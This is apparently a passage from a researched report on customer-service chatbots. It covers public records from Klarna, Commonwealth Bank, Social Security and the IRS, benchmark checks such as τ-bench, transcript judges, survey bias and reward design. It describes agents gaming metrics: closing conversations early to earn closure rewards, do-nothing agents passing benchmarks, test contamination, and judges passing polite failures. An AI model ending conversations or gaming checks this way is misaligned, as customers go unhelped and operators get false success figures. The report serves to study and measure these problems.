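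## What is known about deployed support bots

Outsiders cannot rerun a company's bot with a different prompt to find out why it ends conversations early, so they rely on company announcements, audits of public agencies and customer surveys. Four deployments have a public record detailed enough to compare a claim about speed or containment with later evidence: those at the payments company Klarna, Commonwealth Bank of Australia, the US Social Security Administration and the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). None of the four shows a bot that learned in training to end conversations early, but the two government cases show how a bot's design and the way its results are counted can make unsolved problems look like successes.

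### Klarna's two-minute chats

Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay later or in instalments, launched an assistant built on OpenAI's technology in early 2024. A month later, Klarna (2024) announced that the assistant had held 2.3 million conversations, two-thirds of the company's customer-service chats. The company said that customers resolved their issues in under two minutes, down from 11, that they were as satisfied as with human agents, and that repeat inquiries had fallen by 25%.

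If these figures are right, service became much faster and resolution improved in this deployment. The fall in repeat inquiries is the most important figure, because a bot that closed chats without solving anything would normally bring more customers back. But the figures come from Klarna and cover only the first month. Klarna also gave the fall as a percentage without stating the original rate, so it could mean a drop from 20% of customers to 15%, or from 4% to 3%.

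Part of the decline may also have come from customers avoiding the bot, a possibility that TechRadar's *Europe's largest fintech firm froze recruitment* raised at the time. A later survey by Gartner (2026), a research and advisory firm, makes this plausible. Of 3,566 customers of various companies, only 27% said they would try a chatbot again after a bad experience. People don't always do what they say in surveys, but a count of repeat chats could miss many of the customers a bot had failed.

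Comparing two minutes with 11 may also exaggerate the gain in speed. The older average presumably included difficult cases, many of which people still handle. For example, the average would be 11 minutes if two-thirds of the old chats were simple ones that took five minutes and the rest took 23. If the bot took over only the simple chats, the fair comparison would be two minutes with five.

Klarna began giving human service a larger role in 2025. According to Sacra's *Klarna Monetizes Premium Human Support*, Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that people would provide a VIP service while AI handled the easy questions. Klarna also set out to recruit agents from its own customers, who could log in when demand rose. It kept the bot, and by early 2026 it said the bot did the work of more than 850 full-time agents, up from 700 at launch.

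The company seems to have found its bot useful for simple problems and wanted people for others, so this is weak evidence that the original claims were false and no evidence that the bot ended conversations early. If some of the fall in repeat inquiries came from customers giving up, the counting route would explain that part.

### Commonwealth Bank's missing calls

In July 2025 Commonwealth Bank announced that it would cut 45 customer-service jobs because of a voice bot that had gone live the month before. iTnews' *CBA AI 'voice bot' deployment linked to review of 45 roles* describes the bot as a screening system that identified each caller's question and passed the caller to a specialist where appropriate.

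Commonwealth Bank said its bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week, according to Bloomberg's *Commonwealth Bank Reverses Job Cuts Decision Over AI Chatbots*. The staff's union, the Finance Sector Union, disagreed. It said in *CBA backflips on customer service job cuts, admits they got it wrong* that calls were rising and that the bank was offering overtime and telling team leaders to answer phones. The union took the bank to Australia's workplace tribunal, complaining that it would not be open about call volumes. The bank then reversed the job cuts and confirmed that it had been wrong to decide it no longer needed the jobs, according to Information Age's *CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts, admits error*.

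Both accounts of the calls could be true. If the bot handled 2,000 calls a week that would otherwise have gone to staff, but customers made 3,000 more calls a week, staff would still have had 1,000 more calls than before. Weekly call volumes before and after the launch would show whether staff had less to do. They wouldn't show whether the bot had helped customers, because callers who give up on the bot also reduce the number of calls that reach staff.

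The counting route fits this case best. The bank relied on a figure for avoided calls, which didn't measure solved problems and was a poor guide to how many staff it needed. The dispute was about jobs, and it produced no evidence that the bot had cut callers off. Passing a caller to the right specialist also doesn't count as ending the interaction early.

### Social Security's phone bot

The Social Security Administration pays retirement and disability benefits to about 74 million people. In July 2025 it said its phone bot was handling nearly 41% of calls, according to KFF Health News' *Social Security Praises Its New Chatbot*. The article describes one caller, John McGing, who wanted to know how to prevent overpayments to his son that the government might later claim back. Whatever he said, the bot gave him stock answers to more general questions. It eventually malfunctioned and put him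 through to a person.

Former officials told KFF Health News that the previous administration had tested such a bot but held it back. Marcela Escobar-Alava, then the agency's chief information officer, said her team had wanted to clean up the policy data first so the bot's answers would be accurate and consistent.

A much fuller account comes from the agency's inspector general, who audited the national phone line at a senator's request. SSA Office of the Inspector General's *Social Security Administration's Telephone Metrics* (2025) describes an automated system with menus for routine requests and a chatbot that answers 74 frequently asked questions. The audit divides the year's calls as follows:

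| How the call ended, October 2024 to September 2025 | Calls | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Automation handled it | 35 million | 37% |
| An employee handled it | 33 million | 35% |
| Abandoned, including failed callbacks | 23 million | 25% |
| The caller got a busy message | 3 million | 3% |

The first row covers calls in which the caller used an automated service and did not go on to an employee, so it is effectively a containment rate. The agency counts a caller who hangs up on the automated system as abandoned only if the caller had not given a response or completed a task. It recorded 3.8 million such abandoned calls from May to September 2025. If McGing had hung up after a few irrelevant answers, the agency would apparently have counted his call as handled.

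The agency could not easily find out how often this happened. It reports that 87% of callers who answered its survey had their problem resolved on first contact, but it offers the survey only to callers who speak to an employee, so the figure is not evidence about the bot. People who deal only with the bot can leave feedback on the agency's website, but the agency collects it together with comments on every other kind of service.

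The agency also overcounted automated calls until April 2025 because it counted responses instead of calls. Someone who asked about a replacement card and then about the nearest office counted twice. This makes the growth of automation hard to measure. According to the audit, automated calls averaged almost 2.9 million a month in fiscal year 2025, compared with about 300,000 the year before. By September 2025, after the correction, the number was 1.6 million, according to AARP, an organisation for older Americans, which is still more than five times the earlier level. Part of the difference between 2.9 and 1.6 million may reflect a real fall in calls, because a change in benefits law brought a surge early in the year.

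These counts affect the agency's main achievement, serving 68 million callers in fiscal 2025, 65% more than in the previous year. That increase implies about 41 million callers in fiscal 2024, of whom automation handled roughly 3.6 million and employees the other 37 or 38 million. In fiscal 2025 employees served only 33 million, so the whole increase came from automated calls, whose results the agency did not measure. This calculation is rough because the inspector general did not audit the 2024 figures.

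The average time on hold did fall, from 30 minutes in January 2025 to 7 in September. This average understates the wait because it counts callers who accept the first offer of a callback as having waited zero minutes. Callers who stayed on the line waited 19 minutes on average in September, down from 1 hour 40 minutes in January. Callbacks took about an hour, down from 2 hours 32 minutes.

The bot may have shortened waits by keeping simple questions out of the queue, but staffing also changed. The average wait almost halved in July 2025, when about 1,000 employees from local offices began answering the national line. Foster reports in *Social Security had about 25 million abandoned calls* that the agency reassigned nearly 2,600 employees to support the line in the following fiscal year. The inspector general did not check whether service at the local offices suffered.

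The Social Security Administration's *Inspector General Report Confirms Significant Customer Service Improvements at Social Security* (2025) presented the inspector general's audit as proof of better service. The auditors confirmed that the agency's published phone figures were accurate and that waits were shorter. But accurate figures can still omit what matters most to callers. The agency's commissioner, Frank Bisignano, told members of Congress that he had redesigned its statistics page to emphasise automated calls and play down waiting times, which he thought might discourage people from calling.

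The argument has continued as the numbers have improved. The Daily Upside's *Has Customer Service Actually Improved at the Social Security Administration?* reports that Bisignano claimed an average wait of under five minutes for May 2026. Kathleen Romig, a former agency official, called the figures impressive but worried that he was being selective.

Two of the four routes fit this case. The stock answers McGing heard came from the bot's design, and the agency's count of handled calls would have hidden many failures like his. Nothing suggests that training for speed caused either.

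### The tax authority's chatbot

The IRS bot serves people who owe tax or have not filed a return. The IRS launched it in December 2021 to steer them to online tools so that they wouldn't need to phone, and an internal IRS document later credited chatbots with reducing demand on the phone lines. The agency's watchdog, the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), found in *Opportunities Exist to Improve the Quality of Chat Applications* (2026) that the IRS could not substantiate this claim because it had never analysed how well its chat tools worked.

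The auditors also tried the bot themselves in March 2025. They followed 206 paths through its menus and found answers that needed improvement in 29 (14%). Some contained broken links, and one offered a form without explaining how to fill it in. The auditors then typed 53 terms into the search box, and for 44 of them (83%) the bot either failed to recognise the term or gave an inadequate answer. It responded to "Debit Card" by repeating its opening menu, and for some terms it displayed programming code. The auditors did not weight the terms by how often taxpayers use them, so the failure rate for real searches could be quite different.

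The bot gives only preprogrammed answers, so these failures come from its design and cannot be learned behaviour. The IRS says it has since fixed the links and the inadequate answers.

At the end of a session, the IRS bot asked taxpayers two questions about whether it had helped, thanked them and told them that the agency was collecting their answers to improve its service. IRS officials told TIGTA that they neither collected nor reviewed the answers.

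The IRS gave a different impression to the Taxpayer Advocate Service, which represents taxpayers as an independent office inside the agency. When the office asked for a measure of whether bots resolve people's problems, the IRS replied that its chatbot and voicebot surveys already collected such data, according to the office's *The IRS Does Not Accurately Measure the Quality of Telephone Service*. The surveys it described include a space for comments, which the bot that TIGTA tested did not have, so the two statements may concern different bots. The Taxpayer Advocate answered that satisfaction surveys alone would not show why a conversation had failed.

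Taxpayers reach a live chat with an IRS employee at the end of a session with this bot, but many left before anyone answered. The number of these abandoned chats rose from 33,781 in 2023 (excluding January) to 103,057 in 2024. The IRS leaves them out of its performance analysis, so its figures would not worsen if the bot sent people into a queue that no one answered.

TIGTA also reports that 54% of live chats went unresolved. That figure includes both abandoned chats and chats in which an employee failed to settle the matter, so it is not a failure rate for the bot. It is also uncertain, because some employees entered several result codes for one chat and others entered none. The success code, "resolved or deflected", also covers taxpayers whom an employee only referred to another department.

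The speed figures were no better, because employees often seem to have left finished chats open, and the software closed them only after four hours. Reports based on these handle times showed one employee conducting 603 chats at once, though the system was supposed to allow only three.

The IRS may repeat the mistake with its next measure, the "Customer Response Rate", which it planned to introduce by October 2026. It would add answered calls and live chats to completed paper cases and present the total as the percentage of inquiries resolved, so a chat would count as resolved as soon as someone answered it. The Taxpayer Advocate has asked the IRS to include whether the taxpayer's problem was solved.

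People who phone instead of using a bot can also get poor service. The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration listened to 200 recorded calls to two IRS phone lines and judged that 26% of callers did not receive quality service, according to Journal of Accountancy's *About a quarter of callers to two IRS lines got poor service*. The IRS has no comparable figure for its chatbot.

### What customers say in surveys

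Surveys reach people whom the operators' records miss, though companies with something to sell pay for many of these surveys. Qualtrics, which sells software for measuring customers' experiences, surveyed more than 20,000 consumers in 14 countries for *AI-Powered Customer Service Fails at Four Times the Rate of Other Tasks* (2025). Nearly one in five of those who had used AI for customer service saw no benefit from it, almost four times the rate for AI use in general.

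Some of that gap probably reflects how people come to use these systems. Someone who asks a chatbot to draft a letter has chosen to use it, while a customer with a billing problem may have wanted a person and got a bot. Customers who reported no benefit also weren't necessarily cut off early, since a customer might report none after a bot quickly and rightly passed her to a human agent. About four in five users still saw some benefit.

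In the same survey, 30% of consumers told no one after a bad experience of any kind with a company, nine percentage points more than in 2021, and only 29% told the company directly. Firms that count a customer's silence as a solved problem would therefore miss many of their failures.

In Qualtrics' *The future of customer service* (2026), 7,001 consumers in seven countries rated their latest contact with customer service. AI agents scored 4.41 for friendliness, tied for the highest of any channel, and 4.08 for understanding the problem, slightly below the overall average of 4.16. Qualtrics regards poor understanding as the leading cause of unresolved problems, because ratings for understanding were 4.44 when the agent solved the problem and 2.78 when it didn't. Causation may partly run the other way, since customers who leave without a solution are likely to conclude that the agent didn't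 understand them. Still, judging success by how politely a conversation ends is a poor fit for bots that are better at being friendly than at understanding the problem.

In a survey of 1,000 US consumers by Capacity (2026), a company that sells support automation, 58% felt their problem was only partly resolved, or resolved with lingering concerns, after a support interaction. The survey covered all kinds of support, including phone calls and in-person visits, so the result is weak evidence about bots. It does suggest that companies mark many cases closed while customers still have doubts, though those doubts can prove unfounded, as when a refund arrives the next day.

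Gartner (2026), which also asked about bad chatbot experiences, found that 50% of customers thought service was easier when companies used generative AI. But 87% considered it essential that these companies let them reach a human agent.

### Who bears the cost

A bot with stock answers works best for common questions, so its failures mainly affect people with unusual ones. McGing's question was unusual, and he reached a person only after the bot malfunctioned. Another caller might have assumed that a general answer applied to her case.

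Spanish speakers had fewer options on the IRS chatbot because the Spanish version had no search box, so they could ask only the questions listed in the menus. The search box in the English version failed most of TIGTA's tests, so its absence may have made little difference. Inquisitr's *Social Security Wait Times Have Doubled* (2026) reports that a disability-rights group interviewed 52 attorneys and disability specialists about Social Security's phone system. They said the system makes callers explain their problem aloud before they can reach a person and often misinterprets what they say. The agency called the research biased. The interviewees work with clients who are having trouble, so they can describe the problem well but cannot show how common it is.

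Delays hurt people most when they urgently need money. In one survey, more than a third of Social Security recipients said they could not afford necessities such as food, clothing or housing without their benefits. People who use the IRS bot often already owe tax. TIGTA warns that an inaccurate or incomplete answer could lead them to file an incorrect return or contact the agency again.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a US regulator, described similar harms at banks in *Chatbots in consumer finance* (2023). It estimated that about 37% of Americans had used a bank's chatbot in 2022, and used customers' complaints to show how people could get stuck in loops of unhelpful replies with no way to reach a person. Complaints cannot show how often this happens. TIGTA's later audit examined the IRS's own records, but found the data too unreliable to show how well the agency's chat tools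 were working.

Some of these failures also lead to extra phone calls to companies. According to Smart Customer Service, the call-centre research firm ContactBabel found that about 25% of calls come from customers who have already tried and failed to solve their problem online. ContactBabel also found that the share of web chats handled automatically rose from 5% in 2015 to 53% in 2024, then fell to 46% in 2025, which suggests that automation had reached a limit with older bots.

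## Checking whether the problem was solved

The Social Security Administration knew how many calls its phone bot had handled but not how many callers it had helped. Operators have six main ways to measure how many people a bot helps, but each misses some interactions that end early.

| Check | What the operator records | When the answer arrives | What it misses | How the figure can improve without better service |
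|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final-state check | Whether the records match those a correct solution would leave | At once in a test, or when the last transaction settles in live service | What the bot told the customer | The bot does nothing in cases where no change is correct |
| Customer confirmation | A "yes", a thank-you or a survey rating | At the end of the chat, or never | Customers who don't answer | The bot asks before the customer has tried the fix |
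| Repeat contact | A new contact about the same problem within a fixed window | When the window closes | Customers who give up or come back later | The bot tells customers to wait until after the window |
| Reopened case | A closed case that becomes active again | Days or weeks later | Customers who open a new case instead | The software files late replies as new cases |
| Transcript review | A verdict on the conversation by a person or a model | Minutes with a model, days with people | Events outside the conversation | The bot sounds as if it has succeeded |
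| Randomised comparison | The difference in some outcome between randomly chosen groups | Weeks later | Whatever the chosen outcome misses | The operator leaves out customers whom the bot handed off |

### A test with a known answer

A final-state check requires someone to work out the correct records in advance, which is easiest with an invented company. The best-known test of this kind is τ-bench, built by the bot vendor Sierra. The airline tasks in the training run described earlier also came from τ-bench.

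*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) starts with the company's databases. The retail version has 500 customers, 50 products and 1,000 orders, and the airline version has 500 customers, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations. The agent gets a written policy and a set of tools, some of which only look up records while others change them. The tools enforce some of the policy, for example by returning an error for an unknown payment method. The agent has to apply the rest, such as the number of free bags for each class of passenger.

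Each of the 115 retail and 50 airline tasks includes instructions for the language model that plays the customer and a list of the changes that a correct solution makes to the database. The agent never sees either. In one task, a customer called Mei Davis wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can make only the return or the exchange, she wants whichever saves more money, and she wants to know both amounts. The only correct change to the database is the return of the bottle, and the agent's messages must include 54.04 and 41.64.

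The conversation runs until the customer ends it or the agent has taken 30 actions. Software then calculates the reward

r = r_action × r_output

where r_action is 1 if the final database is identical to the correct one, r_output is 1 if the agent's messages contain the required information, and each is otherwise 0.

This works only if each task has a single correct outcome. Yao and colleagues therefore ran each retail task more than 40 times with a GPT-4 model and examined the tasks it rarely or never solved, in case the instructions were ambiguous.

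GPT-4o, the best model Yao and colleagues tested in 2024, solved 61.2% of the retail tasks and 35.2% of the airline tasks. They also read its failed retail conversations. Of the 36 failures that were the agent's fault, about seven were partial solutions. In one of them, the customer wanted to correct the address on all of his orders, and the agent stopped early, after checking one, though nothing in the test rewarded speed.

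An average also doesn't show whether the agent treats the same problem the same way each time. For this, Yao and colleagues proposed pass^k, the chance that an agent solves a task in all of k separate attempts, averaged over tasks. If the agent tries a task n times and succeeds c times, the estimate for that task is

C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(c, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from c. With three successes in four attempts, pass^2 is 3/6, or 50%, because three of the six possible pairs contain two successes. The similar-looking pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. It suits programming, where a developer can test several solutions and keep one that works, but a customer usually sees only one attempt.

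GPT-4o's pass^8 in retail, the chance of solving the same task in all eight attempts, was under 25%. It would have been about 2% (0.612 to the eighth power) if the model had had the same 61.2% chance on every task, and 61.2% if it had always solved the same tasks and failed the rest. The model evidently solved some tasks reliably and others only some of the time.

### How doing nothing can pass

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) describes τ-bench's comparison as rigorous and says it captures whether the agent understood the task. The exception is when the agent should refuse a request, such as a refund on a non-refundable ticket, because the correct database is then unchanged.

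*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) tested an agent that returned immediately without doing anything. It passed 19 of the 50 airline tasks (38%), more than GPT-4o. In retail, where fewer tasks call for a refusal, it passed 6%. A second trivial agent, which recited all the data it had, passed 40% of the airline tasks and 9.6% of the retail tasks, because the check on messages only tests whether they contain the required text.

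The do-nothing agent scores 38% at every value of k because it does the same thing each time. A real agent's score falls as k rises, so the do-nothing agent looks even better by comparison when consistency is measured. Real agents also lose points by acting when they shouldn't. When Yao and colleagues withheld the airline policy from GPT-4o, its score dropped from 33.2% to 10.8%, far below the do-nothing agent's score.

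An overall score can thus hide a bot that gives up easily. Suppose 19 of 50 tasks require no change and 31 require one. A bot that refuses whenever a case looks difficult might pass all 19 tasks that require no change and 11 of the others. A more persistent bot might pass 8 and 22. Both would score 60%, but the persistent bot would have helped 71% of the customers it could have helped, and the other bot only 35%.

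Reporting the two groups separately would show this difference. A test could also require the agent to look up the ticket before refusing, and to explain the refusal. In their checklist for test designers, Zhu and colleagues recommend publishing the scores of trivial agents, so that readers can at least see how much of a score an agent can get without doing the work.

Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, original)*, a page on a university leaderboard for AI agents, states that 24 of the 50 airline tasks have known faults in their grading or specification. Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, clean)* lists faults such as wrong passenger details, ambiguous instructions and flights whose dates have already passed. Some answer keys require the agent to cancel flights that the policy forbids cancelling, so an agent that correctly refuses would fail. The highest score on the leaderboard was 58.8% with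 all 50 tasks and 83.1% with only the 26 without known faults.

Agents can also get high scores by seeing the test in advance. Princeton HAL's *TAU-bench Airline* reports that one agent's results were removed from the leaderboard in December 2025 because the agent's file of worked examples contained tasks from the test.

### Newer versions of the test

Sierra has since used outside audits by Amazon and others to correct many of the original tasks. Its announcement, *τ³-Bench*, describes fixes to wrong expected actions and tighter grading, but gives no new score for an agent that does nothing.

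The test has also become harder. *τ²-Bench* (Barres and Dong, 2025) added a telecom company whose customers have their own tools, so the agent must guide the customer through some steps. Agents scored significantly lower than in a version where they worked alone. This setup is closer to technical support, where correct instructions don't help a customer who can't follow them. According to *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents*, an agent in the airline and retail parts of τ²-Bench must still leave the database in the right state and convey the essential information.

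In March 2026 Sierra added voice and banking versions of its benchmark. Voice agents solved 26 to 38% of tasks under realistic conditions, with background noise and interruptions, while text agents that reason before replying solved about 85%. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) introduced the banking version, in which the agent must search about 700 internal documents for the relevant rules. All but one of its 97 tasks have a fully automatic check that uses no language model (*Learning on the Job*, 2026).

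Sierra's *τ-knowledge* reports that leading models now routinely solve over 80% of the airline, retail and telecom tasks on the first attempt, but banking tasks remain difficult. The highest score on Artificial Analysis' independent *τ³-Banking Benchmark* was 51.3% in late 2026.

| Test | Model | Solved on one attempt | Solved on every attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retail, 2024 | GPT-4o | 61.2% | under 25% (8 attempts) |
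| Airline, 2024 | GPT-4o | 35.2% | – |
| Banking, March 2026 | GPT-5.2 | 25.5% | 9.3% (4 attempts) |
| Banking, later in 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 37.4% | 20.6% (4 attempts) |
| Banking, late 2026 | Qwen3.8 Max | 51.3% | – |

The last row comes from a different organisation, so part of the gain over GPT-5.5 may reflect a different set-up.

Sierra also reports that the weaker agents in the banking tasks searched the documents once at the start and then relied on those results, even when the customer raised something new. GPT-5.5 kept searching as the conversation changed, but it made fewer searches than GPT-5.2 (9.1 per task against 19.4) because its searches were more precise. Someone who only counted steps would have wrongly concluded that GPT-5.5 was the less thorough agent.

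A recent successor, *τ^τ-Bench* (Shi, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026), tests the developer instead of the bot. A coding agent has to build a complete customer-service agent for a client, and that agent then serves new simulated customers. The coding agents asked the client almost nothing and delivered the first design that ran.

### Checking how the agent got there

Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can leave the right records and still have broken the rules, for instance by entering a return before the customer has agreed to it. A procedure check tests for such faults. Cao and colleagues used six checks, one of which was the comparison, described earlier, of agents' claims with their actions. The other five checked whether the agent's actions followed the policy and whether it described the policy correctly, reported data correctly, respected the customer's wishes and answered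 the customer's questions. They counted a task as solved only if the agent passed all six checks and the benchmark's own test.

| Model | Retail, benchmark's test only | Retail, with procedure checks | Airline, benchmark's test only | Airline, with procedure checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79% | 58% | 60% | 44% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 61% | 27% | 48% | 30% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 68% | 16% | 40% | 9% |

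Between 27% and 78% of the apparent successes, depending on the model and the company, involved at least one violation. Mistral beat Kimi in retail on the benchmark's test alone, but not with the procedure checks included. Models completed between 2% and 24% of tasks properly in all four attempts.

These checks would catch some early endings that a final-state check rewards. For example, an agent might say a ticket is non-refundable without looking it up. If the guess is right, the database ends in the correct state and the agent passes the final-state check. It would still fail the data check, which requires every fact the agent states to come from something it has retrieved.

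The figures depend on a strict standard that disqualifies a conversation for one misquoted rule, just as it does for a forbidden cancellation. GPT-5, a language model, judged the conversations, including its own. Cao and colleagues read all 131 airline conversations that GPT-5 had marked as improper successes and confirmed about 94 to 95%. Reading only those conversations couldn't reveal violations that GPT-5 had missed, but a separate check of 150 randomly chosen assessments confirmed 89%.

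### Reviewing transcripts

Conversations with real customers have no predefined correct outcome to check against, so operators often have a language model read the conversation and decide whether it succeeded. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) compared this method with a final-state check on 2,160 simulated airline and retail conversations. The judge, GPT-4.1 mini, gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time when it read a conversation twice, but it agreed with the final-state check on only 56.2% of conversations. It passed 92.3% of the 1,007 conversations that failed the final-state check.

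Im and a colleague then labelled 120 of the conversations by whether the agent had handled the task correctly, without seeing any automatic verdict. When the results were weighted to represent the full set, the final-state check matched their labels in 82% of cases and the judge in 58%. Nearly all of the judge's mistakes favoured the agent. In 11 of the 120 conversations, the agent had made a change that the policy forbade, such as cancelling a booking that the customer had no right to cancel, and the judge passed all 11.

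A stronger judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, agreed with the two annotators 74% of the time and passed 6 of the 11 forbidden changes. When it also had the policy document, it caught all 11, but it failed 40 of the 55 conversations that the annotators considered entirely correct. Some of this disagreement may be about standards, because the annotators had decided to ignore missteps that the agent later corrected, while a judge with the policy document may have counted them, as Cao and colleagues would have.

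Human reviewers also disagree. The two annotators, working independently, agreed on task correctness for 84% of conversations but on policy compliance for only 65%, which rose to 74% after they met to agree on criteria. Sampling adds uncertainty too. If a firm reviews 200 conversations and finds 10 early endings, the true rate could easily be from 2% to 8%, so the firm couldn't tell whether a new version had made things slightly worse.

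In two of Im's conversations, a transcript judge approved an early ending. Im had added a safeguard in which a second model checked every proposed change to the records. In its strictest setting, the safeguard ended the conversation after repeated objections. The checking model received only the first 800 characters of each message. In one retail conversation, the order status appeared at character 950, so the checking model rejected a legitimate change five times and the safeguard ended the conversation. In the other, the agent gave up on a legitimate cancellation and return after three mistaken rejections. Both conversations failed the final-state check, but the judge passed them, apparently because they were polite.

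Im also tried a rule that needs no language model. It flags cases in which the request called for a change to the records and the agent made none, or the agent made a change when none was called for. The rule caught all 11 forbidden changes and 13 cases in which the agent had failed to make a necessary change. It missed most cases in which the agent made the right kind of change but got the details wrong, and when no change was due, it would pass an agent that did nothing.

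An operator could apply a similar rule to real customers. In the double-charge example, the shop's software could list every billing chat where the records show two payments for one order and no refund. The list would include the customer who got a help link, even though she never complained. It would also include some false alarms, such as a second payment that the bank was about to cancel.

### Asking the customer

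Customers can report problems that don't appear in company records, such as a repaired phone that still drops calls. But few customers answer surveys, so the success rate in a survey can be far from the true one.

A survey can overstate or understate the share of problems the bot solved, depending on which customers reply. Suppose the bot solved 60% of problems, and 20% of the customers it helped answered the survey but only 10% of the others did. The survey would show that 75% of problems were solved. If the customers with unsolved problems were more likely to answer, it would show less than 60%. The survey result can therefore change even when the bot's performance hasn't.

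A customer can confirm at once that a password works, but she can't confirm a refund until it reaches her account. If a bot asks "Did that help?" right after promising the refund, her answer only shows whether she believes the promise.

A firm can also use a model to estimate the rating that each customer who didn't leave one would have given. This gives every conversation a score, which helps the firm find the worst ones. But the model is trained on customers who left ratings, so it may be wrong about those who didn't. It also uses only the transcript, so a friendly conversation that solves nothing may get a high estimate.

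A cheaper safeguard is to telephone a random sample of silent customers a week later. If 100 answer, the firm can estimate the success rate among silent customers to within about ten percentage points, which is imprecise but far better than counting them all as successes.

### Choosing a repeat-contact window

Repeat contacts provide evidence even about customers who ignored the survey. To count them, a firm has to decide how long after a conversation to keep checking, and Alibaba chose three days. A short window misses failures that take time to appear, while a long one includes customers who are contacting the firm about something else.

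Suppose a bot closes 1,000 cases but leaves 200 of the problems unsolved. Of those 200 customers, 120 eventually return and 80 give up. Of the returns, 40% come within a day, 65% within three days, 85% within a week, 95% within two weeks and all within 30 days. Each day, five of the 1,000 customers also get in touch about an unrelated matter, and the software can't distinguish these contacts from returns about an unsolved problem.

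| Window | Real failures caught | Unrelated contacts caught | Total counted | Share of the total that are real failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 48 | 5 | 53 | 91% |
| 3 days | 78 | 15 | 93 | 84% |
| 7 days | 102 | 35 | 137 | 74% |
| 14 days | 114 | 70 | 184 | 62% |
| 30 days | 120 | 150 | 270 | 44% |

Extending the window from three days to seven adds 24 real failures and 20 unrelated contacts. Another week adds only 12 real failures but 35 unrelated contacts, so seven days is a reasonable choice here. The 14-day total of 184 is closest to the true number of failures, 200, but only because the unrelated contacts nearly offset the customers who gave up.

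The best window depends on how soon customers can discover that something is wrong. A customer with a faulty password reset will know within minutes. The customer with the double charge may not notice a missing refund until her next card statement, so even a 14-day window could miss her. A firm can set a separate window for each type of problem. It can also measure the daily rate of unrelated contacts in a later period, when customers have stopped returning about the original problem, and use that rate to subtract unrelated contacts from the window's total. In this example, it would subtract five contacts for each day of the window.

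A window of any length misses the 80 customers who gave up, and poor matching, like the Israeli bank's, misses some who came back. If the firm in the example could recognise only half of its returning customers, it would find 51 of the 200 failures with a seven-day window.

A firm can also easily reduce its count of repeat contacts without helping anyone. If the count covers only seven days, a bot that tells every customer to allow ten working days will have very few repeat contacts, because most customers will wait longer than that before trying again. A firm that hides its phone number will also have very few, because customers will struggle to call back.

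Reopened cases are easier to interpret than repeat contacts because the customer replies to the old case, so nobody has to guess whether the problem is the same. But the count depends on how the software treats replies. If the software locks cases when the bot closes them, returning customers have to start new ones, and the firm's rate of reopened cases is zero.

### Comparing groups chosen at random

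If a firm changes its bot and then sees fewer repeat contacts, the reason may be that customers had easier problems that month. An A/B test between the old bot and the new one rules this out, because both receive the same mix of simple and difficult cases. The same method would have settled whether Klarna's bot was really faster than its staff.

Random assignment also makes the choice of window less important. Unrelated contacts should be equally common in both groups, so they largely cancel out when the firm subtracts one rate from the other, though they add noise to the result.

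The groups have to be large. A common rule of thumb for the number of customers needed in each group is

n ≈ 16 · p(1 − p) / d²

where p is the usual rate and d is the smallest difference the firm wants to be reasonably sure of detecting. If 20% of customers normally return, detecting a change of two percentage points takes about 6,400 customers per group, and a change of one point takes about 25,600. A small business may never have enough.

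The firm must also count every customer it assigned to each bot. If it leaves out those the new bot handed to a person, that bot will look better as it passes on more of the difficult cases. And if the firm stops the test as soon as the new bot is ahead, it will often choose a bot that was ahead only by luck.

Comparing repeat contacts would still favour a bot that drives customers away, so the firm should compare an outcome it can measure even if they don't come back. For double charges, it could count how many duplicate payments in each group were still on customers' cards after 30 days.

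Assigning some customers to human agents is the most direct way to measure early endings. Suppose human agents get 90% of duplicate charges refunded and the bot gets 60%. At least 30% of the bot's customers had a problem that a human agent would have solved and that the bot didn't. If the bot has the same tools and authority as the human agents, most of these cases are probably early endings or mistakes.

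## Paying for solved problems without rewarding haste

An operator that can tell which problems its bot solved can reward the bot only for those. The bot then earns nothing for closing a conversation with the problem unsolved, but it can still have a reason to end early if the operator also penalizes each turn heavily or rewards handoffs generously.

### Repairing a simple reward

Suppose a bot solves 20% of its cases if it closes them after one turn and 80% if it closes them after six. Its trainer first gives it 10 points for every closed case and subtracts 1 point per turn, then changes the reward in four steps.

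| Reward | Close after one turn | Close after six turns | Hand off at once | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 for any closed case, −1 per turn | 9 | 4 | – | Close early |
| 10 only for a solved case, −1 per turn | 1 | 2 | – | Stay |
| The same, but −1.5 per turn | 0.5 | −1 | – | Close early |
| Also −5 for an unsolved exit | −3.5 | −2 | – | Stay |
| Also 3 for a handoff | −3.5 | −2 | 1.5 | Hand off |

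Under the first reward, five more turns only lose the bot 5 points. When only solved cases earn the 10 points, those turns raise the chance of earning them by 60 percentage points, which adds 6 points on average. By the continue-or-close rule, the bot should stay as long as the deduction per turn is less than 1.2 points. The penalty for unsolved exits widens the gap between success and failure to 15 points, which raises that threshold to 1.8.

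These margins are narrow. If six turns solved only 65% of cases, the second reward would again favour closing early, by 1 point to 0.5. The simplest way to widen the margin is to lower the penalty per turn. *Customer Service Operations* (2026), a mathematical model of how firms route customers, assumes a chatbot's time costs almost nothing, so its chatbot makes every programmed attempt before transferring the customer. With a penalty of 0.1 points per turn, the second reward would give 7.4 points for staying and 1.9 for closing early.

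A very low penalty per turn can make the bot keep customers too long, because it undervalues their time. If a solved case earns 10 points, a handoff earns nothing and each turn subtracts 0.1, another turn increases the bot's expected reward whenever it raises the chance of success by more than one percentage point. The bot could then try dozens of unlikely fixes on a customer whom a person could help immediately.

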